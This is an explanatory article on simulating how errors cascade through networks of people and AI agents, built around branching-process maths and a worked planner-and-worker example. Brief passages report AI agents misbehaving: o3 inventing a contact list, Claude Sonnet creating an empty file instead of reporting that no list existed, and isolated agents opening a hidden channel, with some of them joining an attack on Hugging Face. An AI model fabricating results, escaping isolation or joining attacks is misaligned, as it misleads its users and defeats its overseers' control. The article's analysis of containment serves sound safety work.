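# Testing by simulation whether an intervention can contain cascading errors in networks of automated decisions

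## Decision networks, cascading errors and the interventions to be tested

A cascading error is a mistake that spreads because people or automated systems accept one another's outputs as sound. It can arise wherever one decision feeds into the next, such as among officials who rely on each other's reviews, among software agents that share files, and in power grids and markets. Researchers study how these errors spread by running simplified computer models many times. They can also use these models to test an intervention, such as an extra check or a temporary halt, before anyone applies it to the real system.

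The pattern appeared in a small case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents (programs built on large language models that plan and act in repeated steps) share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. o3 asked another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared file system instead of reporting that there was no list. From then on, every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on the task, while people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian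 government, and point out that the agents came from several companies, so a mixture of models had not prevented the spread.

The Village is a decision network, a set of people or automated systems in which the output of one is an input to others. A handoff takes place each time one member passes an output to another. A cascade is all the errors that descend from one first error, so the invented list, the empty file and the work that agents built on them form a single cascade. A lever is an intervention that someone can apply to the network. The Village's operator could have labelled every shared file with its author and source, which would have exposed the empty one. The operator banned o3 only after months of similar fabrications. The ban was a halt, a lever that stops an item, an agent or the whole network.

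### The branching process

The simplest model of a cascade counts errors and ignores everything else about them. Suppose that a faulty output reaches *b* other members on average, and that checks on arrival stop a share *h* of the errors. The average number of new errors that one error directly causes, the propagation number *R*, is then

*R* = *b*(1 − *h*).

Each new error behaves like the first, independently of the rest. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied it in the 1870s to explain why prominent English families died out, and seismologists later reinvented it for earthquakes, as Corral and Font-Clos (2012) recount in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*. After *t* rounds of handoffs, the average number of new errors is *R*ᵗ.

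When *R* is below 1, every cascade dies out. Its average size, counting the first error, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, or 1/(1 − *R*). Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, gives average sizes of two errors at *R* = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. A small improvement in checking therefore reduces the average size far more close to the threshold than well below it.

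When each error causes exactly one further error on average, every cascade still dies out eventually, but some last so long that the average cascade size is infinite in an unlimited network.

When *R* is above 1, some cascades die out by luck and the rest grow until they run out of members to affect. This is the failure regime, the range of conditions in which errors grow or persist instead of dying out. Let *d* be the probability that a cascade dies out. A cascade dies out only if every cascade started by the first error's offspring also dies out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, then *d* = e^(−*R*(1 − *d*)). For *R* up to 1, the only solution is *d* = 1. Above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the probability of dying out, so 1 − *d* is the chance of a large cascade.

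In a network with three recipients per output (*b* = 3), the threshold lies where 3(1 − *h*) = 1, so the checks must stop two thirds of errors. In general, the threshold is *h* = 1 − 1/*b*, which rises to 90 per cent with ten recipients per output.

| Share of errors stopped, *h* | *R* | Chance of a large cascade | Mean cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 94% | grows with the network |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 58% | grows with the network |
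| 0.6 | 1.2 | 31% | grows with the network |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | no finite value |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 |

Real networks are finite, so a large cascade slows down as more outputs go to members that already hold the error. In a big, randomly wired network where each member can take up the error only once, a large cascade at *R* = 1.5 stops after reaching about 58 per cent of the members, the same percentage as the chance of starting one.

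Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. At *R* = 0.9, with Poisson offspring, 41 per cent of first errors cause no others, yet the standard deviation of cascade size is 30, three times the mean. The sizes follow a power law only at *R* = 1, where the probability of a cascade of *s* errors falls in proportion to *s*^(−3/2). Cascades above a given size then become only ten times rarer when that size grows a hundredfold. When *R* is below 1, the probability follows the same curve for small sizes, then declines exponentially and much more steeply from around 190 errors for *R* = 0.9 and around 9 for *R* = 0.6.

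*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) simulated the process on networks of 100,000 and 200,000 members, with *R* between 0.9 and 1.1. When *R* was above 1, the cascades fell into two groups separated by a wide gap, small ones with an exponential cut-off and network-sized ones. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026), which models error in institutions, says the power law holds for all *R* above 1. That is a mistake for this class of model, and it could mislead anyone trying to recognise the failure regime from its statistics. A long, smooth tail of ever larger cascades is a sign that a network is near the threshold, whereas a network well past it produces small failures and enormous ones with little in between.

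Past cascades can also mislead because those that die out at *R* = 1.1 have exactly the same distribution of sizes as all cascades at *R* = 0.91. Each cascade at *R* = 1.1 has an 82 per cent chance of dying out, so ten in a row will do so about one time in seven. An operator who has seen only those ten cannot tell from their sizes that the network is in the failure regime.

### What a lever can change

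Some interventions move the network out of the failure regime by lowering *R*. Checks at handoffs raise *h*, and so do fixed formats for what one agent may pass to another, which Reid and colleagues rate among the most effective preventive measures. Rate limits, limits on delegation and a requirement for two approvals lower *b*. In the example above, with *b* = 3 and *h* = 0.5, the operator can lower *R* to 0.9 by improving the checks until *h* is 0.7 or by cutting the average number of recipients to 1.8. Either change reduces the chance of a large cascade from 58 per cent to zero.

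Other interventions limit the size of a cascade without changing *R*. Suppose *R* stays at 1.5 and a halt stops the whole network after four rounds of handoffs. The average cascade then contains about 13 errors. If the halt comes after eight rounds, it contains about 75. A barrier that divides the network into separate groups of 20 also limits cascades, since none can then exceed 20 errors. These interventions can be very effective, but errors still multiply before the halt or inside the barrier, so they depend on the halt coming quickly or the barrier holding.

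An intervention may also make large cascades rarer without making them any smaller. If more careful work at the first step halves the number of first errors and changes nothing downstream, large cascades happen half as often but do the same damage. The gain can still be substantial. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. This kind of protection has limits. Power engineers' standard rule is that a grid must survive the loss of any single line, and when Kornbluth and colleagues imposed it on simulated grids, it made blackouts much less likely but did not eliminate the catastrophic ones.

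The average number of errors is not enough to distinguish these effects, since all three kinds of intervention reduce it. Reporting only the average can also hide harm. Motter and Yang (2017) warn in *The unfolding and control of network cascades* that suppressing small, frequent cascades sometimes makes large, rare ones more frequent. A useful simulation therefore records the whole distribution of cascade sizes with and without the intervention.

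### What the simple model leaves out

The formula treats *b* as a plain average, but averaging over all members gives the wrong answer when some are much better connected than others. An error that travels along connections tends to reach well-connected members, so *b* should reflect the number of onward connections those members have. Russo examined 33,105 code changes that agents had submitted to 2,731 software repositories, and linked any two that were open at the same time and modified a common file. Across the pooled data, a change picked at random had about 2.6 links, while a change at the far end of a link had about 108 further ones. With *b* = 2.6, an error would have to cross nearly four links in ten to sustain itself; with *b* = 108, about one in a hundred is enough. Russo measured opportunities for spread rather than actual errors, and the pooled figure describes no single repository,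 but the gap shows how inaccurate a simple average can be. Epidemiologists met the same problem with gonorrhoea, which led the list of infectious diseases in the United States in 1970 although infected people passed it to fewer than one partner on average. Motter and Yang report the proposed explanation that a core of 2 per cent of the susceptible population accounted for 60 per cent of infections.

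The share *h* has a similar weakness, because the model treats every check as an independent trial. Suppose that half of all first errors are glaring and half are subtle, and that checks stop 95 per cent of the glaring ones and 45 per cent of the subtle ones. The average is 70 per cent, which for *b* = 3 gives *R* = 0.9, so cascades should die out. But if subtle errors lead only to more subtle errors, those errors have an *R* of 1.65 and keep spreading. This is a practical concern when agents share a base model, because a checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks and pass the subtle errors it needs to stop. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and others on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

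Errors that appear together may have a shared cause rather than having spread from one to another. Russo illustrates the difference with a hypothetical example. A coding agent rewrites the function that decides which days belong to a billing period and wrongly drops the last day. A second agent, working on the same file, adds a function for the length of a period, sees its test fail against the new code, and makes the test pass by dropping the last day as well. This is a cascade, because reverting the first change leaves the second error in place, and the new function still counts 30 days in March. The errors would have had a shared cause if several changes had failed their tests only because the shared function was broken. Repairing that function would then have fixed them all.

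Records of failures often do not show which of the two happened. For transmission lines, *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) estimates *R* at 0.28 by dividing the number of follow-on outages by the number of outages that preceded them. Because this calculation counts follow-on outages whatever their cause, a storm that knocked out one line after another would raise the estimate even if no line had overloaded its neighbour.

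Members also respond to combinations of inputs. Someone may reject an odd claim from one colleague but accept it from three, and a power station may survive the loss of one neighbour but not two. Motter and Yang regard this need for reinforcement as a main difference between cascades and ordinary epidemics. They add that a failure in a grid can jump to a distant station while those in between keep running. The simplest branching process leaves out both effects, as well as overload, in which errors create extra work that weakens the checks. It also assumes that connections stay fixed. But in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation used a shared software cache as a message board, a channel that no map of the network would have included.

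Simulation can include many of these complications because it can follow each member and each handoff separately. But every complication adds a quantity to the model, and the modeller has to give it a value. Setting these values from measurements of the real system is called calibration. Where no measurements are available, the modeller has to assume the values.

### Sources of the approach

The propagation number comes from epidemiology, where it describes how many people one patient infects. Planning for component failure with redundancy and checkpoints comes from reliability engineering. The study of topology, the pattern of who passes outputs to whom, comes from network science.

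A related threshold appeared early in the theory of computing. John von Neumann asked whether a circuit can give correct answers when each of its gates, the elementary units of logic, fails independently with some fixed probability. Raginsky (2003) explains in *A phase transition and stochastic domination in Pippenger's probabilistic failure model* that if this probability is small enough, engineers can build, for any logical function, a circuit whose chance of error stays below a constant bound. If the probability is too large, the guarantee fails, because a circuit is no more reliable than its last gate. The mechanism differs from that of a branching process because every gate can produce new errors, which the circuit has to keep correcting. Nicholas Pippenger later found a problem with the assumption of independence. A circuit that works at one failure rate may stop working at a lower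 one, because its design can use the failing gates as a source of random numbers. He therefore dropped the requirement that gates fail independently and instead set an upper limit on each gate's chance of failure that holds whatever happened to the gates before it.

There is still no standard protocol for testing an intervention on a decision network. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a survey of the reliability of AI agents, lists how to map dependencies, design checkpoints and use redundancy across a system's layers as open research problems. Methods also differ in what they measure. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do not use a single *R*. They run the same task twice through a team of language-model agents, once with an inserted error, and score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. They then estimate how strongly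 each agent passes on several kinds of error, and chain these estimates along the team's workflow to predict the change in the final output. Across three base models, the predicted ranking of experimental conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. The method predicts how much an inserted error will change the team's output, not the probability that the team gets the task wrong.

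## A planner and its workers: a complete test on a small network

Testing an intervention by simulation takes seven steps: draw the network, set its parameters, plant errors, measure how they spread, apply each intervention at equal cost, vary the assumptions and state a verdict. The example below uses an invented organisation, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. A test on a real network would involve the same calculations.

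### Drawing the network and setting its parameters

The network has 100 planners and 400 workers, who could be people or software agents. In each round, every planner writes one plan, which yields separate instructions for an average of four workers. Each plan also goes to an average of 0.4 other planners. Every worker writes one report a round, which goes to an average of one planner and 0.4 other workers. The number of recipients per output follows a Poisson distribution. A shared queue distributes the work, so a report seldom returns to the planner whose instructions led to it. Each round has an average of 1,000 handoffs: 400 from planners to workers, 400 from workers to planners, 160 between workers and 40 between planners.

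Each recipient's routine check stops half of the errors that arrive, so *h* is 0.5. Each error that gets past the check spoils one of the recipient's outputs. A faulty plan reaches four workers on average, so it causes an average of 2.0 worker errors. The same calculation for the other three paths fills in the rest of the table.

| | New planner errors | New worker errors |
|---|---|---|
| One planner error causes | 0.2 | 2.0 |
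| One worker error causes | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A modeller would usually draw a real network from an organisation chart or a computer system's configuration, and either can omit real connections. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reports that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents made contact in July 2026 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even the investigators' data lacked a small part of the communication.

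The four entries in the table are assumptions here, but the operator of a real network could measure them by planting tracer errors, which are harmless false claims that are easy to recognise wherever they appear. The 2.0 is the number of worker errors that planner errors caused, divided by the number of planner errors, and the other three entries are ratios of the same kind.

Ordinary error logs are harder to use because they seldom record which error caused which. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) addresses this problem in simulated blackouts, where failed lines, lost load and disconnected stations contribute to one another. Its method starts with a guess of 0.5 for every entry in the table and divides the credit for each new failure among the failures that came just before it. Suppose that one planner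 error and five worker errors precede a new worker error, and that the current estimates are 2.0 worker errors caused by each planner error and 0.2 by each worker error. The expected number of new worker errors is then 2.0 from the planner error and 1.0 from the five worker errors together, so the planner error gets two thirds of the credit. After dividing the credit for every error, the method recalculates the table, and it repeats both steps until the entries stop changing.

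Either way, the estimates are uncertain. If 100 tracer errors in workers' reports lead to 50 planner errors, the estimate is 0.5, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, which is wide enough to affect the verdict.

### When two kinds of error grow together

A planner error causes 2.2 new errors in all, and a worker error causes 0.7. Neither number alone shows whether the number of errors will grow, because each kind of error leads to the other. Starting from one planner error, the next five generations contain on average 2.2, 1.8, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.9 errors. Growth is uneven at first because planner errors produce mostly worker errors, which cause fewer new errors. The mix gradually settles at one planner error for every two worker errors, after which each generation is 1.2 times as large as the one before.

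That settled growth factor can be found without following the generations. Suppose that a generation contains one planner error and *w* worker errors, and that the next has the same mix but is *R* times as large. Counting planner errors gives 0.2 + 0.5*w* = *R*, and counting worker errors gives 2.0 + 0.2*w* = *Rw*. Eliminating *w* leaves (*R* − 0.2)² = 2.0 × 0.5, so

*R* = 0.2 + √(2.0 × 0.5) = 1.2,

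with *w* = 2. Mathematicians call this number the largest eigenvalue of the table. It plays the part that *b*(1 − *h*) plays in a network with only one kind of member, and the threshold is again 1.

*Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains the same criterion for infections and gives an example in which the total number of new infections per case is misleading. One type of infection causes 1.2 new infections on average, yet the outbreak dies out with an *R* of 0.8. A third of those new infections are of a second type, which causes only 0.7 new infections each and never causes the first type. Brouwer also stresses that the eigenvalue describes only the start of an outbreak.

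The planner network shows the opposite mistake. Someone who studied either the planners or the workers alone would find a reassuring result, with each error causing only 0.2 others. The errors grow only because of the loop between the two groups. Qi and colleagues found a milder version of this in their simulated blackouts, where the system was closer to the threshold once they accounted for the links between kinds of failure.

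The chance of a large cascade also depends on where the error starts, although *R* does not. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the chance is 40 per cent for an error in a plan and 22 per cent for an error in a worker's report.

### Spending a fixed number of inspections

The intervention in this test is a second reader who inspects a random share of handoffs and catches every error in the handoffs inspected. The added work is measured by the number of inspections per round.

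Inspecting half of the handoffs inside each group takes 100 inspections and halves both 0.2 entries, but *R* falls only to 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. Inspecting all 200 still leaves *R* at exactly 1, because the loop from planners to workers and back can sustain the errors by itself.

Inspecting the instructions that planners send to workers is more effective. The share of errors that inspection must stop depends on how many later crossings from planners to workers each crossing causes. An error that has just crossed spreads among workers and becomes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 worker errors on average, counting itself. Each of these causes 0.5 planner errors, which makes 0.625, and spread among planners multiplies that by 1.25, to about 0.78. Each planner error then causes 2.0 worker errors, so one crossing leads to 1.5625 later crossings. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2012), in *Extending the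 type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, call this quantity the target reproduction number, *T*. Errors die out if inspection stops more than 1 − 1/*T* of those crossing from planners to workers, which here is 36 per cent.

The path from workers back to planners has the same *T*, since any loop that uses one path must also use the other. Stopping 36 per cent of errors in either direction alone is enough to bring *R* to 1. The required share falls to 20 per cent in each direction if the second reader inspects both, and to 16.7 per cent if the inspections cover every handoff in the network. Shuai and colleagues prove that when *R* is above 1, a narrower target always requires a larger cut than a wider one that includes it.

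A larger cut on one path can require fewer inspections than a smaller cut across all handoffs, depending on how many handoffs the path carries. Inspecting 36 per cent of 400 instructions takes 144 inspections a round, and inspecting 16.7 per cent of all 1,000 handoffs takes 167. The two totals would be equal if instructions made up 0.167/0.36, or about 46 per cent, of all handoffs. They make up 40 per cent, so targeting them takes slightly fewer inspections. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* uses the same reasoning for epidemics, multiplying the share of a group that needs protection by the group's share of the population.

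For a fair comparison, every lever in the next table has the same budget of 200 inspections a round and is tested with one error planted in a plan. Depth is the number of handoffs between the planted error and the last error that descends from it.

| Where the 200 inspections go | *R* | Mean cascade size | Mean depth | 95th percentile of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 1.20 | grows with the network | grows with the network | grows with the network |
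| All handoffs within groups | 1.00 | no finite value | no finite value | about 50 |
| A fifth of all handoffs | 0.96 | 37 | 6.0 | 26 |
| Half of the instructions from planners to workers | 0.91 | 13 | 3.6 | 15 |

The mean cascade is almost three times larger with even inspection because 0.96 and 0.91 are both close to the threshold, where a small difference has a large effect.

Inspecting half of the reports from workers to planners also gives an *R* of 0.91. A planner error then leads to 20 errors on average, compared with 13 under the other intervention, because inspecting reports can't stop it on its first step. A worker error leads to 7.5 errors instead of 9.3. If first errors are equally likely in every output, four fifths of them occur among workers, and both interventions average ten errors per cascade. An operator who knows where first errors occur can therefore choose between the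 two interventions even though they have the same *R*.

### A halt after a delay

Halting the whole network does not change *R*, so its usefulness depends on its timing. Suppose the routine checks deteriorate until they stop only one error in six. Every entry in the original table then rises by two thirds, and *R* reaches 2. With the settled mix of errors, a halt after five generations leaves an average of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 errors for each first error, and a halt after ten leaves 2,047. At the original *R* of 1.2, they would leave about 10 and 32. A slow halt is therefore tolerable when *R* is near the threshold but nearly useless when *R* is well above it.

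How much a delay matters depends on how many generations pass during it, and therefore on how fast the members work. Ten minutes is less than one generation among people who answer once an hour, but ten generations among programs that answer every minute. Motter and Yang make the general point that anyone trying to detect a cascade in real time must collect and process data faster than the cascade spreads.

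Of the 63 errors, 32 belong to the latest generation and have not yet been passed on. If the network restarts before anyone removes them, the next round adds 64 more. Even a careful clean-up may fail, because at *R* = 2 a single active error that reviewers miss has about a 91 per cent chance of starting another large cascade if it is in a plan, and about a 62 per cent chance if it is in a worker's report. *Public health interventions for epidemics* describes the equivalent in a disease model, where the reproduction number returns to its basic value without treatment and isolation. A halt is most useful when the operator repairs the checks as well as removing errors before restarting.

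To compare halting with inspection on an equal budget, the operator has to decide how many inspections a lost handoff is worth. If it is worth one, halting the example network for one round, which loses 1,000 handoffs, uses as much of the budget as five rounds of 200 inspections. Halting less than once every five rounds would then use less of the budget than inspecting every round, but the operator should also count the errors that spread before each halt.

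### Separating the effect of a lever from chance

The figures in the table of inspections come from branching-process formulas. A simulation should reproduce them closely, and checking that it does is a good way to test the program before anyone adds features the formulas cannot handle, such as overload or a map of real connections. The program plants an error in one plan, uses random numbers to decide at each handoff whether the error gets through, and repeats this thousands of times for each lever. A run stops when no active errors remain or when the cascade passes a limit, such as 1,000 errors, above which it counts as large.

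Chance can easily hide the effect of a lever in such runs. With even inspection, 17 per cent of planted errors cause no others, while one cascade in twenty lasts for 26 generations or more. A batch of runs with a lever may therefore look worse, by chance, than a batch without one. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, note that a purely beneficial intervention, such as a vaccine, can appear to increase disease in this way.

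Paired runs reduce the problem by giving both versions the same luck. Each run without the lever has a partner with the lever that uses the same random numbers, and the analysis averages the differences within pairs. If *V*₀ and *V*₁ are the variances of the outcome in the two versions and *C* is their covariance, the variance of the average difference over *n* pairs is

(*V*₀ + *V*₁ − 2*C*)/*n*.

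*C* is zero when the runs are independent. If the versions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, pairing the runs gives the same precision with a tenth as many. In disease models, Klein and colleagues measured reductions of more than tenfold for some applications.

Most programmers try to achieve this by starting both versions from the same seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why that is not enough. Suppose the program uses its first random number to decide whether worker 1 accepts a faulty instruction, its second to decide how many people receive worker 1's report, and its third to decide whether worker 2 accepts a faulty instruction. If an inspection stops the error before it reaches worker 1, the program skips the decision about the report, and worker 2 gets the second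 number instead of the third, even though the lever never acted on worker 2. From that point on, the two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the lever. The average for each version is still correct, but pairing the runs is much less useful.

Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as the handoff from planner 12 to worker 40 in round 3. The same handoff then gets the same random number in both versions, whatever happened earlier. If a lever makes a check stricter, some errors get through in both versions, some get through only without the lever, and the rest never do, so in the planner network the lever can only remove errors from a run. If it adds errors in even one pair of runs, the program contains a mistake, although in a network with overload the added errors could also be a real side effect.

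Buffalo and colleagues also describe a simple placebo test. The modeller adds an intervention that runs all its steps but changes nothing, such as a second reader who inspects handoffs and never catches an error. In every pair, the runs with and without the placebo should give identical results. Any difference means that the random numbers no longer match between the two runs, though identical results do not prove that the program is correct.

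The modeller has to decide how to label the random draws, because no program can make that choice. Suppose an intervention sends an instruction to worker 7 instead of worker 3. The modeller can attach the random draw to the instruction or to the pair of sender and worker. Attaching it to the instruction treats the two workers as interchangeable once the model has accounted for their known differences. Attaching it to the pair allows for differences that the model leaves out, but then the handoff has no exact counterpart in the other version of the simulation, so the modeller can compare only averages over many handoffs.

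### Measuring the worst cascades

The mean cascade size is the right basis for estimating total damage, but the 95th percentile of depth is a better measure of how long a bad cascade lasts. With even inspection, the average cascade ends after six generations, but 17 per cent of cascades that start with a planner error reach a tenth. An operator who planned for the average could wrongly conclude that a halt after ten generations would hardly ever be needed.

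The 95th percentile does not show how bad the worst 5 per cent of runs are. An intervention that cut the chance of a large cascade from 40 per cent to 4 per cent could therefore give a low 95th percentile even though large cascades still occurred. The simulation should count large cascades separately, but the number of runs limits which rates it can rule out. If the true chance of a large cascade is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand runs without a large cascade are thus compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent, and 10,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.03 per cent, whether or not the runs are paired.

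Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the damage. Motter and Yang define risk as the probability of a cascade times the damage it does. If a large cascade does 10,000 times as much damage as a typical small one, then large cascades at a rate of 0.03 per cent carry about three times as much risk as all the small ones together. The operator would then need far more than 10,000 runs, or a method that concentrates the runs on conditions that make large cascades more likely.

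### Varying the assumptions

More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance but don't correct errors in the assumptions. Sensitivity analysis examines those errors by changing the parameters and repeating the test. One useful form is to find the value at which a lever stops working. The next table shows such values for the two levers that bring *R* below 1 in the comparison at 200 inspections.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Inspecting half of the instructions fails if it is | Inspecting a fifth of all handoffs fails if it is |
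|---|---|---|---|
| Planner errors caused by one worker error | 0.5 | above 0.64 | above 0.55 |
| Share of errors that the second reader catches | 100% | below 72% | below 83% |
| Further worker errors per worker error through an unmapped channel | 0 | above 0.17 | above 0.08 |

The targeted lever has the wider margin on all three assumptions. But for the first assumption, the confidence interval from 100 tracer errors reached 0.64, the point where that lever fails. To bring the upper end of the interval below 0.55 for even inspection, the operator would need more than 700 tracer errors in workers' reports. The last row shows that an unmapped channel through which every sixth worker error caused one more would be almost enough to defeat the targeted lever.

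Changing one assumption at a time can make a lever look more reliable than it is. The targeted lever still holds *R* at 0.97 if a worker error causes 0.6 planner errors, or if the second reader catches 80 per cent of errors. If both are true, *R* is 1.05 and the lever fails. A sound analysis therefore samples all the uncertain values at once, repeats this many times, and reports how often each lever works.

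A change in the pattern of work can reverse the ranking. Suppose that planners write two plans a round instead of one and that the table of who causes what stays the same. There are now 1,440 handoffs, and 800 of them, or 56 per cent, are instructions from planners to workers, which is above the 46 per cent limit. Two hundred inspections cover only a quarter of these instructions and leave *R* at 1.07, while spreading the inspections evenly over all handoffs leaves it at 1.03. Targeting instructions and targeting reports worked equally well at the start, but now only targeting reports brings *R* below 1, with inspection of half of the workers' 400 reports giving 0.91.

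The example assumes that the second reader has to check each worker's instructions separately. If the reader could spot the error by reading the plan once, before it is split up or shared, that single inspection could stop the error on every path out of the planner. The reader would then need to check 31 per cent of plans, which is 31 inspections a round instead of 144, and fewer than any option in the table of inspections. The operator of a real network should therefore find out early whether errors are visible in the plan.

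### Checking the model and stating a verdict

Validation means comparing the model's predictions with data not used to set its parameters. With twelve weeks of tracer records, for example, the operator could fill in the table of who causes what from the first eight weeks and predict the cascades in the last four. The comparison should cover the whole distribution of sizes and depths, since a model can match the average and miss the long cascades. The operator can also check the settled mix, which in the example without inspections is one planner error for every two worker errors in long cascades. If the later records showed equal numbers, something in the table would be wrong, even if the predicted growth rate were right.

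Qi and colleagues used their estimated table to predict the joint distribution of failures, then compared it with the distribution in a larger set of simulated blackouts. They found that the branching process needed far fewer cascades to give a good estimate. Their data came from a simulator, so the match shows that the branching process summarizes the simulator well, but it cannot show that the simulator resembles a working grid.

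A harder test is to predict what happens when conditions change. Suppose staff absences weaken the routine checks for a few weeks, so that they stop 40 per cent of errors instead of 50. The planner model predicts that *R* will rise from 1.2 to 1.44. If *R* rises by about that much, there is some reason to trust the model's predictions about levers, which also change *h*. Accurate predictions for quiet weeks would give much less reason to trust them, particularly for the largest cascades. These are rare, and Motter and Yang point out that the records are thinnest for the events that are most important to predict.

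The verdict should include the conditions it depends on. In the example, each planner makes one plan per round and the budget is 200 inspections. Inspecting half of the instructions or half of the reports then lowers *R* from 1.2 to 0.91, and errors die out. Inspecting instructions is better if most first errors arise in plans, but inspecting reports is safer if planners may become busier. Because the key estimate is based on only 100 tracer errors, an operator could justify a trial on part of the network, with a fast halt available, but not a promise that errors will stay contained.

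## Grant-review panels: a formula for when errors spread

The planner network is invented, but similar arithmetic could apply to real institutions. In *Civilizational Metamaterials*, the independent researcher David Orban proposes a formula for *R* in organisations that use AI, and a trial of it in government grant-review panels. Metamaterials are engineered materials whose repeating internal structure gives them unusual properties, such as blocking waves of certain frequencies. Orban suggests that an institution's rules for passing decisions along could similarly block certain errors.

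### When decisions outrun checks

Orban starts from a mismatch between how fast AI systems make decisions and how fast people can check them. The two speeds used to be roughly equal because people did both jobs. In the near future Orban describes, software agents act thousands of times a second, while a person still needs 0.2 to 2 seconds for each assessment.

His example is an environmental agency that used to check 200 permit applications a year, each taking an analyst about 40 hours, for a total of 8,000 hours. Consultants with AI tools now submit 2,000 applications of the same apparent quality, which would take 80,000 hours to check. The analysts cannot tell a careful application from a fabricated one without a full review, and approving a fraudulent one could end their careers, so they put the decisions off.

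In a small model, a claim is genuine with probability *p*, acting on a genuine claim gains *U*, acting on a false one loses *L*, and checking reduces the payoff by *C*. On average, acting without a check is worth *pU* − (1 − *p*)*L*, checking first is worth *pU* − *C*, and waiting is worth 0. With *U* = 100, *L* = 600 and *C* = 40, checking first is best when 90 per cent of claims are genuine, since it yields 50 against 30 for acting without a check. When only 30 per cent are genuine, waiting is best, because checking first loses 10 and acting without a check loses 390.

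Orban calls the result the Freezing Equilibrium and thinks that institutions can escape it by sharing the cost of checking. In this model, nobody's payoff depends on what anyone else does, so each analyst would wait even if all the others acted. The word "equilibrium" wrongly suggests that they are waiting for one another.

A frozen institution passes on no errors. Orban's formula describes the situation where people act without adequate checks and errors spread. The formula has no term for time or workload, so the mismatch in speed affects *R* only if the modeller lowers the share of errors stopped by hand.

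### The formula

In the notation used so far, Orban proposes that

*R* = *b*(1 − *v*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *gvh*).

Here *b* is again the average number of recipients of an output, and *h* is the share of errors that checks stop. The new quantity *v* is the share of content with attested origin, meaning a digital signature or similar record shows where it came from and how it has changed. The last factor contains an interaction term, *g*, between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0, attestation and checking act as independent filters, and an error has to get through both.

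Orban calls the formula a "phenomenological ansatz", meaning that he assumed its form and has not derived it from any mechanism. He compares it to Hooke's law for springs and says its justification has to be empirical. But Hooke's law came from measuring springs, and Orban has not yet reported any measurements of institutions.

Suppose that each output reaches ten others. Without attestation, checks must stop 90 per cent of errors to bring *R* down to 1. (At *b* = 50, a value that Orban offers only as an illustration, they would have to stop 98 per cent.) If half of the content has attested origin and *g* is 0, the requirement falls to 80 per cent. With *g* = 1, the threshold is the solution of

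5(1 − *h*)(1 − 0.5*h*) = 1,

which is *h* ≈ 0.69. The interaction term therefore matters about as much as attesting half of the content did in the first place.

The formula's exact form matters too. Orban tries two alternatives to the factor (1 − *gvh*). One uses the average of *v* and *h*, (1 − *g*(*v* + *h*)/2), and lowers the required *h* to 0.57. The other uses the square of their product, (1 − *g*(*vh*)²), and gives 0.77. An institution that stopped 65 per cent of errors would be safe if the average were used, but in the failure regime under the other two forms. Orban acknowledges the spread of about 20 percentage points and concludes that only data can determine the threshold.

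The averaging form also contradicts Orban's statement that the interaction disappears in all three forms when either control is absent. With *b* = 10 and no attestation (*g* = 1), the averaging form puts the required *h* at 0.83 instead of 0.90, which makes ordinary checks more effective than their catch rate allows.

### What attested origin can stop

Orban distinguishes three classes of attestation. Cryptographic attestation attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, so that anyone can detect tampering. It fails if someone steals the signing key. Institutional attestation relies on the reputation of the body that signs. A log that nobody can rewrite prevents the body from later denying what it signed, but doesn't help if the body is corrupt or careless. Orban warns that perfect signatures from a corrupt institution are more dangerous than poor signatures from a sound one, because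 they give false assurance.

Context binding, the class that Orban adds, ties a credential to a period, a jurisdiction and a purpose. He imagines a procurement panel that receives an AI-written application citing a partnership with a university. A recognised research council has signed the claim and the partnership was real, but it ended six months ago. The claim passes because the signature is valid and the signer is trustworthy. An expiry date that software can read would immediately show that the claim is out of date, without anyone having to look up the partnership.

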